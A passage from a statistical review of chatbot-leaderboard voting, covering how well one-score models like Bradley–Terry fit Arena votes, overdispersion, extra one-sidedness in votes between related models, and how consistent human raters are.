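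Makur and Singh then applied the test to the most frequently compared models on Arena, in groups of 5 to 21. They used at most 200 votes per pair and dropped pairs with fewer than 30. They simulated votes that followed the Thurstonian model and set the cut-off at the value that 5% of the simulated totals exceeded. They then randomly split the real votes in half many times. The total exceeded the cut-off in about 10% of the splits for small groups and about 60% for the group of 21. The normal and logistic curves gave similar results, so switching between them does not fix the poor fit.

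Makur and Singh conclude that groups of about nine models fit well, but the test is weaker for small groups. With the same number of votes per pair, the smallest departure from the rule that the test can detect is twice as large for 5 models as for 21, so a small group could break the rule as badly as a large one without failing the test. The 60% is not a p-value, because all the splits reuse the same votes.

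Makur and Singh kept track of which answer came first, so some of the misfit could come from voters favouring one side of the screen, which has nothing to do with the models. If voters do this, A's win rate against B depends on A's position, and a single score per model cannot reproduce that.

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, removed this complication by randomly swapping the two sides in 1.49 million Arena battles among 129 models. They used half the battles to construct two extra terms for the Bradley–Terry model, then checked whether these terms improved its fit to the other half. Terms based on the models' scores did not improve the fit significantly, but terms that can represent circular patterns did, with a p-value of 0.001. They tried the circular terms only after the others had failed, but doubling the p-value to allow for two attempts still leaves strong evidence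 against the one-score rule.

### Separating the cyclic part

A rejection doesn't show how large the misfit is. Xing measures the misfit by splitting the log-odds of all pairs into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. The score part is the closest match to the observed log-odds that scores can produce, with each pair weighted by its share of the votes, and the cyclic part is the remainder. The weighted sums of squares of the two parts add up to that of the observed log-odds, so the cyclic part's share of the total is well defined.

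In Xing's example, A is the best of three systems, B is second and C is last. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C. Every majority favours the better system, but the difference between B and C is much easier for voters to notice. If all pairs meet equally often and ε is small, each system's score is the sum of its log-odds against the other two, divided by three:

- A: (ε + ε)/3 = 2ε/3
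- B: (−ε + 5ε)/3 = 4ε/3
- C: (−ε − 5ε)/3 = −2ε

B therefore ranks above A, although most voters prefer A to B and the votes were counted correctly. The pairwise differences around the loop from A to B to C and back to A sum to 5ε, and the scores are off by a third of that sum for each pair. The cyclic part makes up 31% of the total.

The reversal survives at realistic sizes. With ε at 0.4 and 100 votes on each pair, the results would be roughly these:

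| Pair | Votes for the first system | Win rate the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 47% |
| A against C | 60 | 73% |
| B against C | 88 | 75% |

A wins 120 votes in total and B wins 128. Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins when all pairs meet equally often, so B comes first by about 21 Elo points. The formula for small ε would put this lead at 46 points. Okahara and colleagues warn of such discrepancies, noting that with win-or-lose votes the Bradley–Terry fit may not recover the score part exactly, even when the comparisons are perfectly balanced.

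More votes would make the wrong order look more certain. With 1,000 votes per pair, a typical 95% interval for B's lead would run from about 3 to 40 points. But a test of fit on the same votes would reject the one-score rule, because the round trip would be about 15 standard errors from zero.

The example satisfies moderate transitivity but not strong transitivity, which would require A to beat C at least as often as B does. The reversal depends on this failure of strong transitivity. Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair meets equally often and strong transitivity holds, Bradley–Terry scores approach the correct order as votes accumulate, even if the log-odds don't add along chains.

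### How large the cyclic part is on Arena

Xing applied the split to a public set of 57,477 Arena battles. Xing dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. These pairs form 43 independent cycles. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total. Noise creates a cyclic part even when the one-score rule holds, so Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores and simulated 2,000 new sets of votes from them. The cyclic part averaged 2.5% in the simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them.

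The most extreme triangle of models was 3.0 standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among so many triangles. The evidence comes from a slight excess across the whole network, so it isn't enough to identify any three models whose majorities truly run in a circle.

The result also depends on how ties are counted and which pairs are included. It held when Xing required 50 decisive votes per pair (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008) instead of 100. Counting ties as half a win for each side raised the p-value to 0.06, and adding sparsely compared pairs weakened the result further.

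Xing measures how much information is lost by using one score per model. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. Part of this loss is noise, and a rough correction leaves 0.0013 bits. When the log-odds are small, the loss in nats is one-eighth of the average square of their cyclic part. By that rule, 0.0013 bits corresponds to a typical error of about two percentage points in the predicted win rate of a close pair.

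Xing attributes the cyclic part to voters' limited attention. They may overlook an important difference in one pair and notice a trivial one in another. Xing acknowledges that pooling votes from different people and prompts could produce the same pattern. The simulations assume that votes are independent. If the same people voted repeatedly on the same pairs, the recorded win rates would vary more than the simulated ones, and the cyclic share would rise even if the one-score rule were true.

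### More variation than coin tosses allow

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) measured this extra variation in much larger samples in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. For each pair, they divided the squared difference between actual and predicted wins by the variance that independent votes would produce. If the model is right and votes are independent, this ratio should average 1 after allowing for the fitted scores. It was 1.71 in the Arena log that ends in August 2024, 1.13 in a release of votes from 2025, and about 0.7 in Mosteller's baseball data.

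A given ratio is stronger evidence when it comes from more data. *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) gives an example from Saxony, where the number of girls in families of eight children varied 1.08 times as much as coin tosses would. With 35,000 families, that ratio is overwhelming evidence of extra variation, but with a few hundred it could easily be chance. Arena's 2024 log has a ratio of 1.71 across 2,650 pairs, which is about 25 standard errors above 1. The 2025 release has a ratio of 1.13 across 981 pairs, which is nearly 3 standard errors above 1.

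The usual remedy is to multiply every standard error by the square root of the ratio. *Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (2026) applies this kind of correction to single-patient medical trials.

| Votes | Variance ratio | Intervals become wider by | A margin of ±10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 log | 1.71 | 31% | ±13 |
| 2025 release | 1.13 | 6% | ±11 |

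A ratio of 1.71 means that 100,000 votes give about as much precision as 58,000 independent ones. This correction assumes that more votes would average out the extra variation. That is reasonable if the variation comes from people who vote repeatedly, but not if some pairs have true win rates that differ from what the scores predict. In that case, the ratio grows with the number of votes per pair, because chance errors shrink while those differences remain.

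The two Arena figures fit this second explanation fairly well. The 2024 log has about 430 decisive votes per pair, and a typical departure of two percentage points would produce a ratio of 1.71. The 2025 release has roughly 90 votes per pair, and the same departure would produce a ratio of about 1.15, close to the observed 1.13. The match is only suggestive, because repeat voters who favour particular models could create a similar pattern and the two sets contain different models. Xing's much smaller sample also implies a departure of two percentage points.

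### Why flexible models gain so little

If circular preferences were large and stable, a model that allowed for them should predict new votes better. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) describes one that gives each system a list of numbers instead of one score. With a long enough list, it can represent any circular pattern.

Bakshi and colleagues tested a version with four extra numbers per system, along with other flexible models. They fitted each one to part of the votes and used it to predict the rest, which were either a random fifth of the votes, all the votes on a fifth of the pairs, or later votes. The standard Bradley–Terry model, extended to allow for ties, had an error of about 1,050 millinats (thousandths of the natural unit of information) per vote. The flexible models reduced this by at most 0.2 millinats, or 0.02%, and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs left out of the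 fitting.

Tang and colleagues similarly found that models that allowed for circles did slightly worse than Elo, which rules them out, at predicting each Arena vote from the votes before it. Elo had an average error of 660.7 millinats, compared with 661.1 for a circular version of Elo and 661.9 for a method that used each pair's own win rate. These figures aren't comparable with the 1,050, which includes predicting ties.

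This doesn't contradict the tests of fit. Xing's corrected estimate is that using scores loses about 0.9 millinats of information per decisive vote, so even a perfect model of the win rates would gain very little. It takes about 2,400 votes to measure a departure of two percentage points from the win rate the scores predict for one pair, and the average pair in the 2024 log has fewer than a fifth of that, so a model with a separate adjustment for each pair mostly fits noise.

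Tang and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulations. When players had few games, models with one score per player predicted better, even though their assumptions were wrong. Flexible models predicted better only once players had more games. Arena has many votes per model, but even when the researchers fitted both kinds of model to the whole log of votes, the one that allowed circular patterns was barely better. Arena's circular patterns therefore seem weak as well as hard to learn.

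### From rejection to practical damage

With millions of votes, a test can reject a statistical model whose errors are too small for most readers to care about. For example, when Bakshi and colleagues corrected the scores on a long leaderboard for unusually one-sided votes between related AI models, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.9999 with the old one. Scores moved by 2.2 Elo points on average and 8 at most, and no AI model moved more than three places.

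Predictions for close pairs are less reliable. Near a 50% win rate, two percentage points are equivalent to 14 Elo points, more than the gap between many neighbours on Arena's list. In mid-November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 4 points, so its predicted win rate in their direct battles was 50.6%. If true win rates scatter around the predictions with a standard deviation of two percentage points, there is about a 39% chance that most voters would prefer Argon, even if both scores were known exactly. For the fourth-placed system, 19 points behind Carbon, the chance is about 9%. These figures assume that the 2026 votes differ from the predictions as much as the earlier votes did.

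A published interval for a score gap doesn't include this uncertainty, because it covers the gap between the best-fitting scores. Multiplying the interval by 1.31 wouldn't solve the problem, because the wider interval would still shrink towards zero as votes accumulate, while the departure for a particular pair would stay the same. A reader who wants to know which of two systems people prefer in direct comparison needs votes between those two systems.

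The damage can be much greater when a site never shows certain pairs. Tang and colleagues simulated five players whose true win rates satisfy strong transitivity. Player 2 would beat player 3 in 60% of games and do at least as well as player 3 against everyone else. But player 3 plays only the weakest player and wins 99% of those games, while player 2 plays stronger opponents. With unlimited games, the fitted scores would put player 3 about 640 Elo points ahead of player 2. In a simulation of 10,000 games, player 3's 90% bootstrap interval was far above player 2's.

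No test of fit could detect this error, because the players meet in a single chain of four pairs, with no cycle to check. Arena's network has many cycles, so a mistake this extreme is unlikely among systems that have met many of the same rivals. But when a retired system and a newer one never met, their predicted win rate depends only on the one-score rule.

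## Why votes between related models are more one-sided than the scores predict

When people choose between two versions of the same AI model, or between a larger and a smaller model from the same generation, the better one wins more often than the leaderboard scores predict. Thurstone's full law can account for this because it lets the correlation between people's impressions of two items differ from pair to pair, while Case V assumes it is the same for every pair.

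### Debreu's near-duplicates

The economist Gerard Debreu raised the problem in 1960, in a review of Luce's book on the choice axiom, using an example about recordings of music. Suppose people choose between two recordings of a symphony, or between one of them and a string quartet. Nearly everyone finds the first recording slightly better, so it beats the second 90% of the time. But the choice between symphony and quartet is a matter of taste, and listeners split about evenly whichever recording of the symphony is offered.

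No set of single scores can reproduce this. If the second recording wins half its contests with the quartet, then under the one-score rule the first recording must win 90% of its contests with the quartet. In reality it might win 52%, because few people who wanted a quartet would switch for a slightly better performance.

Later writers replaced the recordings with buses. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) gives a version in which half of all travellers prefer red buses to blue ones, and half prefer company A's red bus to company B's. Luce's axiom then implies that two-thirds would take a red bus if both red buses and a blue one were available, even though only half prefer red.

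### How correlation sharpens a comparison

If two models have equal spreads, a positive correlation ρ between their impressions multiplies the comparison spread by √(1 − ρ). This smaller spread makes the votes more one-sided for the same score gap. Two models that would split the votes 60 to 40 with no correlation would split them 64 to 36 with a correlation of 0.5, and 79 to 21 with a correlation of 0.9.

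Near-copies should make highly correlated impressions on voters. A question that suits one version of a chatbot usually suits the other, and a voter who dislikes the tone of one answer probably dislikes the tone of both. These shared reactions cancel out when the voter compares the answers, so the vote depends on the few details that differ.

Researchers outside AI have studied the same effect. The idea that dissimilar options are harder to compare goes back to work by Tversky and Russo in 1969, according to *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024). In that paper's own model, a comparison is easiest when one option is at least as good in every respect, so the person has no trade-off to weigh. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) describes a model by Natenzon in which people learn about options from noisy signals. The similarity of the options determines how strongly the noise is correlated,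 and choices are less random when the options are easier to compare.

*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) gives the general formula, known as the moderate utility model:

P(x beats y) = F( (u(x) − u(y)) / d(x, y) )

Here u is an option's score, d is a distance between the two options, and F is a rising curve such as Thurstone's Φ. Thurstone's law is a special case in which d is the comparison spread. Choices that follow this formula satisfy moderate stochastic transitivity, so majorities can't form a cycle. They can still violate strong transitivity, as Debreu's listeners do. Tang and colleagues' proof that Bradley–Terry scores approach the right order relies on strong transitivity, so it doesn't apply when some pairs are much more strongly correlated than others.

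### Fitting correlations to Arena's votes

In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Siavash Ameli and three colleagues at Berkeley estimated correlations from nearly 1.4 million Arena votes on 129 chatbots. These chatbots form 8,256 possible pairs, of which voters had compared 3,455, so a separate correlation for every pair was out of the question. Instead, the researchers gave each chatbot a variance of its own, d, and a position λ in a three-dimensional space. The square of the comparison spread for chatbots i and j is then

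dᵢ + dⱼ + |λᵢ − λⱼ|²

where the last term is the squared distance between their positions. Chatbots that lie close together have a smaller comparison spread. The votes alone determine the positions, since the model has no information about which company made which chatbot.

The researchers combined this with their richer model of ties, which gives each chatbot up to 20 numbers and uses them to calculate a separate tie tendency for each pair. The table shows how the two additions affected the Rao–Kupper model. Lower values are better in the last two columns.

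| Additions to the Rao–Kupper model | Parameters | Loss per vote on the full data | Error on held-out votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 1.0095 | 52.8 |
| Correlations | 646 | 1.0089 | 52.6 |
| 10 tie numbers per chatbot | 1,419 | 1.0055 | 32.7 |
| 10 tie numbers and correlations | 1,935 | 1.0049 | 32.0 |
| 20 tie numbers per chatbot | 2,709 | 1.0050 | 53.0 |
| 20 tie numbers and correlations | 3,225 | 1.0044 | 55.8 |

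Most of the improvement came from the tie model. With ten tie numbers per chatbot, the error on held-out votes fell by 38%, but with 20 the model was fitting noise and the gain disappeared. Adding correlations made little difference to predictions. In the ordinary Bradley–Terry model without ties, it raised the held-out error slightly, from 30.0 to 30.4.

The correlations had more influence on the ranking. Ameli and colleagues compared the rankings from 30 statistical models and found that they grouped more by how each model treated correlations than by how it treated ties. Any two rankings still agreed on the order of at least 98% of pairs, and the top places were stable. Since the correlations barely improved predictions, rankings that include them are not necessarily more accurate.

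### Why votes on pairs can't reveal the correlations

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that, for three or more items, infinitely many combinations of scores and correlations give exactly the same win rates for every pair. In the simplest case, all the items have equal scores. Every pair then splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are, so nobody could estimate the correlations even from unlimited votes.

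The theorem also limits what Ameli and colleagues' results can show, because votes alone don't determine the comparison spread of each pair. A 60% win rate could come from a small score gap with a small spread or a large gap with a large spread. Ameli and colleagues state that votes do determine the spread, though not the correlations behind it, but their estimates depend on the assumption that three dimensions are enough.

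Choices among three items contain the missing information. If A, B and C have equal scores and uncorrelated impressions with the same spread, people choose each of them a third of the time. If A and B are instead near-copies, people choose C about half the time and split the rest between A and B. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that such choices determine all the scores and correlations, except for the scale's arbitrary zero point and unit, and anything that affects every item equally.

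They also tested how well the fitted correlations predict an individual's choices. Given a simulated person's ranking of four items, the model had to predict which of two others that person would prefer. The items had equal average scores but strongly correlated impressions. A model fitted to pairs was right 50% of the time, while one fitted to best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. On real data about films, jokes and sushi, the best-of-three model did better than the one fitted to pairs but only slightly better, if at all, than a simple model with no correlations. The correlations it found were plausible, such as 0.56 between *Spider-Man* and its sequel in Netflix ratings.

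Each Arena battle has only two answers, so finding correlated impressions in the votes requires outside information about which models resemble each other.

### Versions, sizes and models from one lab

Bakshi and colleagues used the models' family trees. Before looking at the votes, they sorted pairs into four groups: versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, and unrelated models. They then added a multiplier k for each group to the Bradley–Terry model:

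log-odds that i beats j = k × (sᵢ − sⱼ)

The multiplier is 1 for unrelated pairs. If it is above 1 for another group of pairs, votes in that group are more one-sided than the scores alone predict. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%.

The main data came from the Arena log for 2023 and 2024. After the researchers dropped ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes, 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs remained. Of these pairs, 17 matched two versions of the same model, 49 matched two sizes of the same model, and 119 others matched models from the same lab. The researchers repeated the analysis on a separate release with newer models from 2025.

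| Relation | Example | 2023–24 log | 2025 release | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions | GPT-4 from March and June 2023 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) | 1.35 (1.12–1.62) |
| Sizes | Llama 3 8B and 70B | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) | 1.25 (1.17–1.34) |
| Same lab | Different generations from one lab | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) | 1.12 (1.07–1.17) |

The brackets give 95% intervals. Those for the 2023–24 log come from resampling whole model families, which makes them wider than resampling single pairs or voters would. The 2025 release has a thirteenth as many votes, so each of its multipliers is uncertain. A joint test that included pairs with as few as 30 decisive votes still rejected the hypothesis that all three multipliers equal 1, with a p-value of 0.008 after a correction for overdispersion.

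In the 2023–24 log, the multiplier is larger for more closely related models, as expected if voters' impressions of them are more strongly correlated. If impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated, the multipliers imply correlations of 0.47 for versions, 0.37 for sizes and 0.20 for models from one lab. But impressions of unrelated models are probably somewhat correlated too. If their correlation is 0.3, the other three become 0.63, 0.56 and 0.44.

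Meta's Llama 3 models are a clear example. The 70B model won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive battles with the 8B model, but their results against the same other models predict a win rate of 60.3%. On the Elo scale, the gap between the two is 105 points based on the direct votes and 73 points based on their results against other models. The difference of 4.4 percentage points is about eight times the standard error of the direct win rate, so chance in those votes can't explain it.

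Bakshi and colleagues got similar results from a simpler calculation that doesn't require fitting multipliers. For each pair, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by shared opponents. Under the one-score rule, the slope between the two should be 1. It was 0.99 for unrelated pairs, but 1.28 for pairs of versions, 1.23 for pairs of sizes and 1.10 for other pairs from one lab.

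### Checks on ties, prompts and timing

Votes between related models could differ from other votes for reasons unrelated to similarity. They might come from different prompts, for example, or from the weeks after a launch, when Arena shows new models more often. The table gives the multipliers from the 2023–24 log under some of the alternatives Bakshi and colleagues tried.

| Check | Versions | Sizes | Same lab |
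|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, without ties | 1.37 | 1.26 | 1.12 |
| All ties included, using Davidson's model | 1.21 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| Each tie counted as half a win | 1.19 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Coding prompts only | 1.32 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| Prompt mix matched to that of unrelated pairs | 1.37 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| Separate scores for each week | 1.36 | 1.23 | 1.13 |
| First four weeks after launch left out | 1.64 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

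All the multipliers stay above 1. Similar launch dates don't seem to be the cause, since unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

The treatment of ties matters most, especially for versions. Voters declined to pick a winner in 44% of battles between versions and 43% of those between sizes, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. Thurstone's law with a tie threshold predicts that near-copies will produce both more ties and more one-sided decisive votes, because a smaller comparison spread leaves more differences too small to notice and the better model wins a larger share of the rest. If two equal but unrelated systems tie 35% of the time, dividing their comparison spread by 1.37 would raise that to 47%. This agrees only roughly with the observed 44%, because the voting figures include "both are bad" votes, which have little to do with how close the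 answers are. Bakshi and colleagues estimated ties and one-sidedness separately and left the combined model for later work.

### Answers that look alike

Family labels are only a stand-in for similarity, so Bakshi and colleagues also measured how alike the answers were in wording, formatting and meaning. In the 2025 release, pairs whose wording was one standard deviation more similar had a multiplier 1.12 times as large. Once the model included similarity of wording, the family labels added almost nothing. Votes were less one-sided for pairs whose answers differed greatly in length.

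The results were less clear-cut in a release of about 106,000 votes from the summer of 2024. Formatting predicted one-sidedness best, and the family labels still added information after the model had accounted for wording or formatting. The difference in size between the two releases doesn't explain the different results. In both releases, however, wording and formatting predicted one-sidedness better than meaning did. Perhaps voters find it easier to spot the better answer when two answers have the same layout and much of the same text. When one answer is short and the other is long, voters also have to decide how much detail they want.

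These results conflict with Xing's limited-attention account, in which voters overlook differences that are hard to see and so split more evenly than they would after careful study. Near-copies ought to be among the hardest pairs to tell apart, yet their decisive votes are more one-sided than the scores predict. Xing noticed that the most circular triangles on Arena tended to involve closely related versions, but attached no significance to this.

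Both accounts use the same formula, a score gap times a multiplier for each pair. They differ on which pairs have large multipliers, and votes alone aren't enough to determine this. Limited attention could still help explain the extra ties between related models.

Some evidence from outside Arena also favours Xing's prediction. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts, and found that choices between model-written summaries were less one-sided when the summaries were closer in meaning. The same data gave a multiplier of 1.17 for two summaries from one model, but the effect almost disappeared when the researchers analysed only the data meant for training, and they considered the test inconclusive.

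### Menus of three and ratings on a slider

Arena's votes can't show whether a near-copy of a model takes votes mainly from that model, as in the bus example, so Bakshi and colleagues ran an experiment with AI judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 prompts from Arena. Four other models made 138,400 judgements comparing these answers in pairs and in threes.

In the main comparison, each menu contained answers from three models: a first model, an unrelated outsider and a third model. The third was either a close relative of the first or an unrelated model of similar strength. Under Luce's axiom, the third answer should not affect the odds of choosing the outsider over the first model. But a relative raised those odds by about 10%, with a 95% interval of 5% to 17%. The effect had the same direction for all four judges.

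When the researchers compared choices within each prompt instead of pooling all prompts, the average increase fell to about 3%, with an interval from −3% to 9%. Two of the judges still showed a clear effect. Pooling can create the effect because relatives tend to do well on the same prompts. Suppose two relatives always beat the outsider on half the prompts and always lose to it on the other half. When only one relative competes with the outsider, each wins half the time. When all three compete, the outsider still wins half the time, but the relatives split the other half evenly, so the outsider's odds over the first relative rise from even to 2 to 1. This would happen even if the choices on each prompt followed Luce's axiom.

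Human ratings measure correlated impressions more directly. In the PRISM dataset, 1,396 people rated two to four answers on one screen with a slider from 1 to 100. Bakshi and colleagues subtracted each model's average rating, then calculated the correlation between the ratings of two answers on the same screen. It was 0.50 for versions, 0.27 for sizes and 0.33 for other models from one lab, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models. By Thurstone's formula, these correlations would produce multipliers of 1.31, 1.08 and 1.13, which are broadly similar to Arena's.

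However, PRISM has only two pairs of versions. Bakshi and colleagues looked at which answer people rated highest and found a clear sign that near-copies took votes from each other for only one pair, Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1.

### Shared tastes as a rival explanation

The multipliers don't prove that similar answers make an individual vote sharper. Lasting differences between voters could have the same effect if they concern something that relatives share, such as a chatty tone. Take two versions, new and old, and an unrelated rival. Half the voters like the tone of the family and half dislike it:

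| | Voters who like the tone | Voters who dislike it | All voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version beats rival | 82% | 38% | 60% |
| Old version beats rival | 73% | 27% | 50% |
| New version beats old | 62% | 62% | 62% |

Each group's votes fit the one-score rule. But the pooled results against the rival imply that the new version should beat the old one 60% of the time, and it wins 62%. That corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.26, the same as for sizes on Arena. The disagreement about tone pulls votes in matchups with the rival towards an even split, but it doesn't affect the choice between related models.

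Differences between prompts can have the same effect as differences between voters if a family of models does well on some topics and badly on others. Bakshi and colleagues tested this by sorting prompts into 20 topics and giving each model a separate score for each topic. The multipliers rose instead of falling. But 20 topics are too coarse to rule out differences between prompts within a topic. The researchers also say they can't separate similarity within a vote from shared tastes among voters.

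Which explanation is correct matters if the voters change. Multipliers that come from disagreement about a family's style would shrink if the site attracted people with more uniform tastes, while those that come from easier comparisons should be more stable.

### Comparing a new version with the old one

Correcting for relatives hardly changes the order of the leaderboard, partly because about 89% of votes are between unrelated models. No two versions or sizes of a model swapped places in the 2023–24 log. The predicted odds between relatives are less reliable than the order, which matters to a lab that wants to know how often people would prefer its new version to the old one. On held-out votes from 2024, the log-odds that plain scores gave for related pairs needed to be about 9% larger. This is much less than the 37% for versions because the 9% is averaged over all related pairs, most of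 which share only a lab.

The multiplier can't reverse the order of two models, and it has little effect when their scores are close. If Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had a multiplier of 1.37, Carbon's predicted win rate would rise only from 50.6% to 50.8%. For two versions 50 points apart, the same multiplier would raise the higher-scoring version's predicted win rate from 57% to 60%.

Applying 1.37 to every new release would be risky. When Bakshi and colleagues applied the multipliers from the 2023–24 log unchanged to newer models, they overcorrected the odds. A multiplier of about 1.1 for all related models fitted the newer votes best, but the gain in accuracy over plain scores was too small to establish.

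Direct votes between the two versions avoid the problem. Bakshi and colleagues simulated 66 pairs of versions and sizes, using the multipliers they had estimated, and recorded the typical error in the new model's estimated win rate against the old one:

| Decisive votes for the new model | All against the old model | Against unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.8 points | 5.8 points |
| 300 | 2.8 points | 3.9 points |
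| 1,000 | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3,000 | 0.9 points | 2.7 points |

Reducing the error to 3 percentage points takes about 260 direct votes, or about 1,000 indirect votes (votes against unrelated models). Adding indirect votes doesn't remove their bias, so their error never falls below about 2.5 points, and about 400 direct votes are more accurate than any number of indirect ones. If the true multipliers are smaller than those used in the simulation, the bias is also smaller and direct votes have less of an advantage.

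Fewer direct votes are also needed to tell which of two related models ranks higher. For two models 20 points apart, it takes about 1,200 votes before a 95% interval for the gap excludes zero. A multiplier of 1.37 reduces that to about 620.

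## How consistent individual raters are

The models of choice described so far treat voters as interchangeable. They assume that two people who see the same answers are equally likely to prefer the first one, and they give ten votes from one person the same weight as one vote each from ten people. Studies measure how far real raters depart from these assumptions by having several people judge the same answers, or one person judge them twice.

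### How often two people agree

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Two people gave the same verdict 63% of the time on the opening question and 67% on the follow-up. Choosing at random between a win for either side and a tie would produce 33% agreement. When both people picked a winner, they agreed 81% or 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The vote counts imply that two people picked opposite winners in about one case in eight, and that more often one person picked a winner while the other called a tie.

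Ties matter even more in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), where people compared AI-generated research ideas. Two people gave the same verdict 44% of the time and picked opposite winners 10% of the time. In the remaining 46%, one picked a winner and the other called a tie. Agreement rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies treat ties the same way.

Agreement also depends on what people are judging. In *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025), two experts compared AI-generated animations of a moving human figure made of dots and agreed on the better one about 95% of the time. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers compared AI-generated research ideas and agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time in the 3,888 battles that at least two of them judged. The value of an untested research idea is much harder to judge than whether a figure walks naturally,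 which most people can see at once.

Agreement also depends on how far apart the systems are in quality. In the MT-Bench study, people agreed with GPT-4's judgments about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched and nearly always when they were very unequal. Agreement between people probably rises similarly, so an average over unequal pairs is likely to overstate how well voters agree about the closely matched systems at the top of a leaderboard.

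A ranking can be stable even when raters often disagree. If 60% of people prefer one answer, two people chosen at random agree only 52% of the time, yet 1,000 votes leave almost no doubt about which answer the majority prefers. *Ideation Arena* recalculated its ranking 200 times, each time with a random half of the raters, and found an average correlation of 0.980 with the full ranking. The correlation is inflated because the full ranking includes each half's votes, but it still shows that much of the disagreement averages out.

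### Crowd votes and expert votes

Members of the public agreed with experts on the dot animations 84% to 89% of the time, compared with 73% to 83% in Arena's check with graduate students. The animation experts agreed with each other about ten percentage points more often than the public agreed with them, so the public's votes were noisier but tended to favor the same animations.

*SciArena* (2025) describes a platform on which researchers compare AI answers to questions about the scientific literature. Three of its developers reviewed 150 votes from the public and felt able to assess 133. Of those, they considered 74% clearly reasonable, 17% debatable and 9% wrong. This is a lenient test, because the reviewers were assessing votes already cast and might have voted differently themselves in some of the cases they accepted.

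How people read may help explain why they disagree. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), people who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read the text, while people who went back and forth between the two answers at least twice were more likely to disagree. People may switch more when the answers are close, so switching doesn't necessarily cause the disagreement.

### How often one person repeats a choice

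The largest repeat test covered here comes from *SciArena*. Its first 20,832 votes came from 102 researchers who had each published at least two papers and completed an hour of training. The developers sampled 400 pairs of answers and had the researchers judge them again after at least two weeks. The researchers gave the same verdict 94% of the time. A second expert from a similar field agreed with the original verdict 82% of the time.

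The ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were much less consistent, choosing the same answer 68% of the time when asked again three days later. Their task was probably harder, because both answers came from the same AI model and differed only in whether the model had used personal information about the participant. Participants could also answer "about the same", and switching to that answer counted as inconsistent.

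A repeat rate gives a measure of how noisy a person's choices are. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability p each time, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². A repeat rate of 68% corresponds to a p of 80%, and a rate of 94% to a p of 97%. These are rough averages, since p is surely closer to 50% for some pairs than for others.

If experts differed only through momentary noise, they would agree with each other as often as with their own earlier verdicts. In *SciArena*, they agreed with each other 82% of the time and with their own earlier verdicts 94% of the time, which suggests that most disagreement between experts reflects lasting differences in taste or knowledge. However, some experts may have remembered their first verdict, which would make them look more consistent than they were.

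*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports a smaller test in which people rated how similar two answers were, then rated them again later in reverse order. They gave exactly the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases. The test did not measure the stability of preferences.

Nobody seems to have published repeat judgements by ordinary Arena voters. The public log can't supply them, because a voter who gets the same two systems again normally sees different answers, often to a different question. The log also omits the text of the prompts and answers. We therefore don't know how much of the noise in Arena's votes comes from people changing their minds.

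### Sharp and blunt judges

People also differ in how reliably they notice a difference of a given size. Xing measured this with data from a 2017 experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters controlled how much better one bar was, in steps from zero to three. Xing estimated a slope for each person, the increase in the log-odds of choosing correctly per step.

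The judges' slopes ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, and the slope for all choices combined was 1.14. With a difference of one step, the least accurate judge would be right 61% of the time and the most accurate 94%. In Thurstone's terms, the least accurate judge's comparison spread was six times the most accurate judge's. Each person made about 1,270 choices, so chance can't explain such a wide range. But the task had a right answer and depended on eyesight, so the range for chatbot votes could be quite different.

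Pooling votes from more and less consistent raters changes the shape of the curve that relates scores to votes. Suppose one rater has a slope of 2.5 and another a slope of 0.5, and both judge every pair equally often. The last column shows what the one-score rule would predict from the pooled result for a gap of 1.

| True score gap | Sharp rater picks the better system | Blunt rater picks it | Pooled votes | One-score rule |
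|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 62% | 77% | 77% |
| 2 | 99% | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 82% | 91% | 98% |

When votes from a consistent rater and an inconsistent rater are pooled, the curve relating win rate to quality gap is too flat at large gaps. The consistent rater already picks the better system almost every time at small gaps and can hardly improve, while the inconsistent rater still makes mistakes at large ones. The systems are still ranked in the correct order, because both raters favour the better one.

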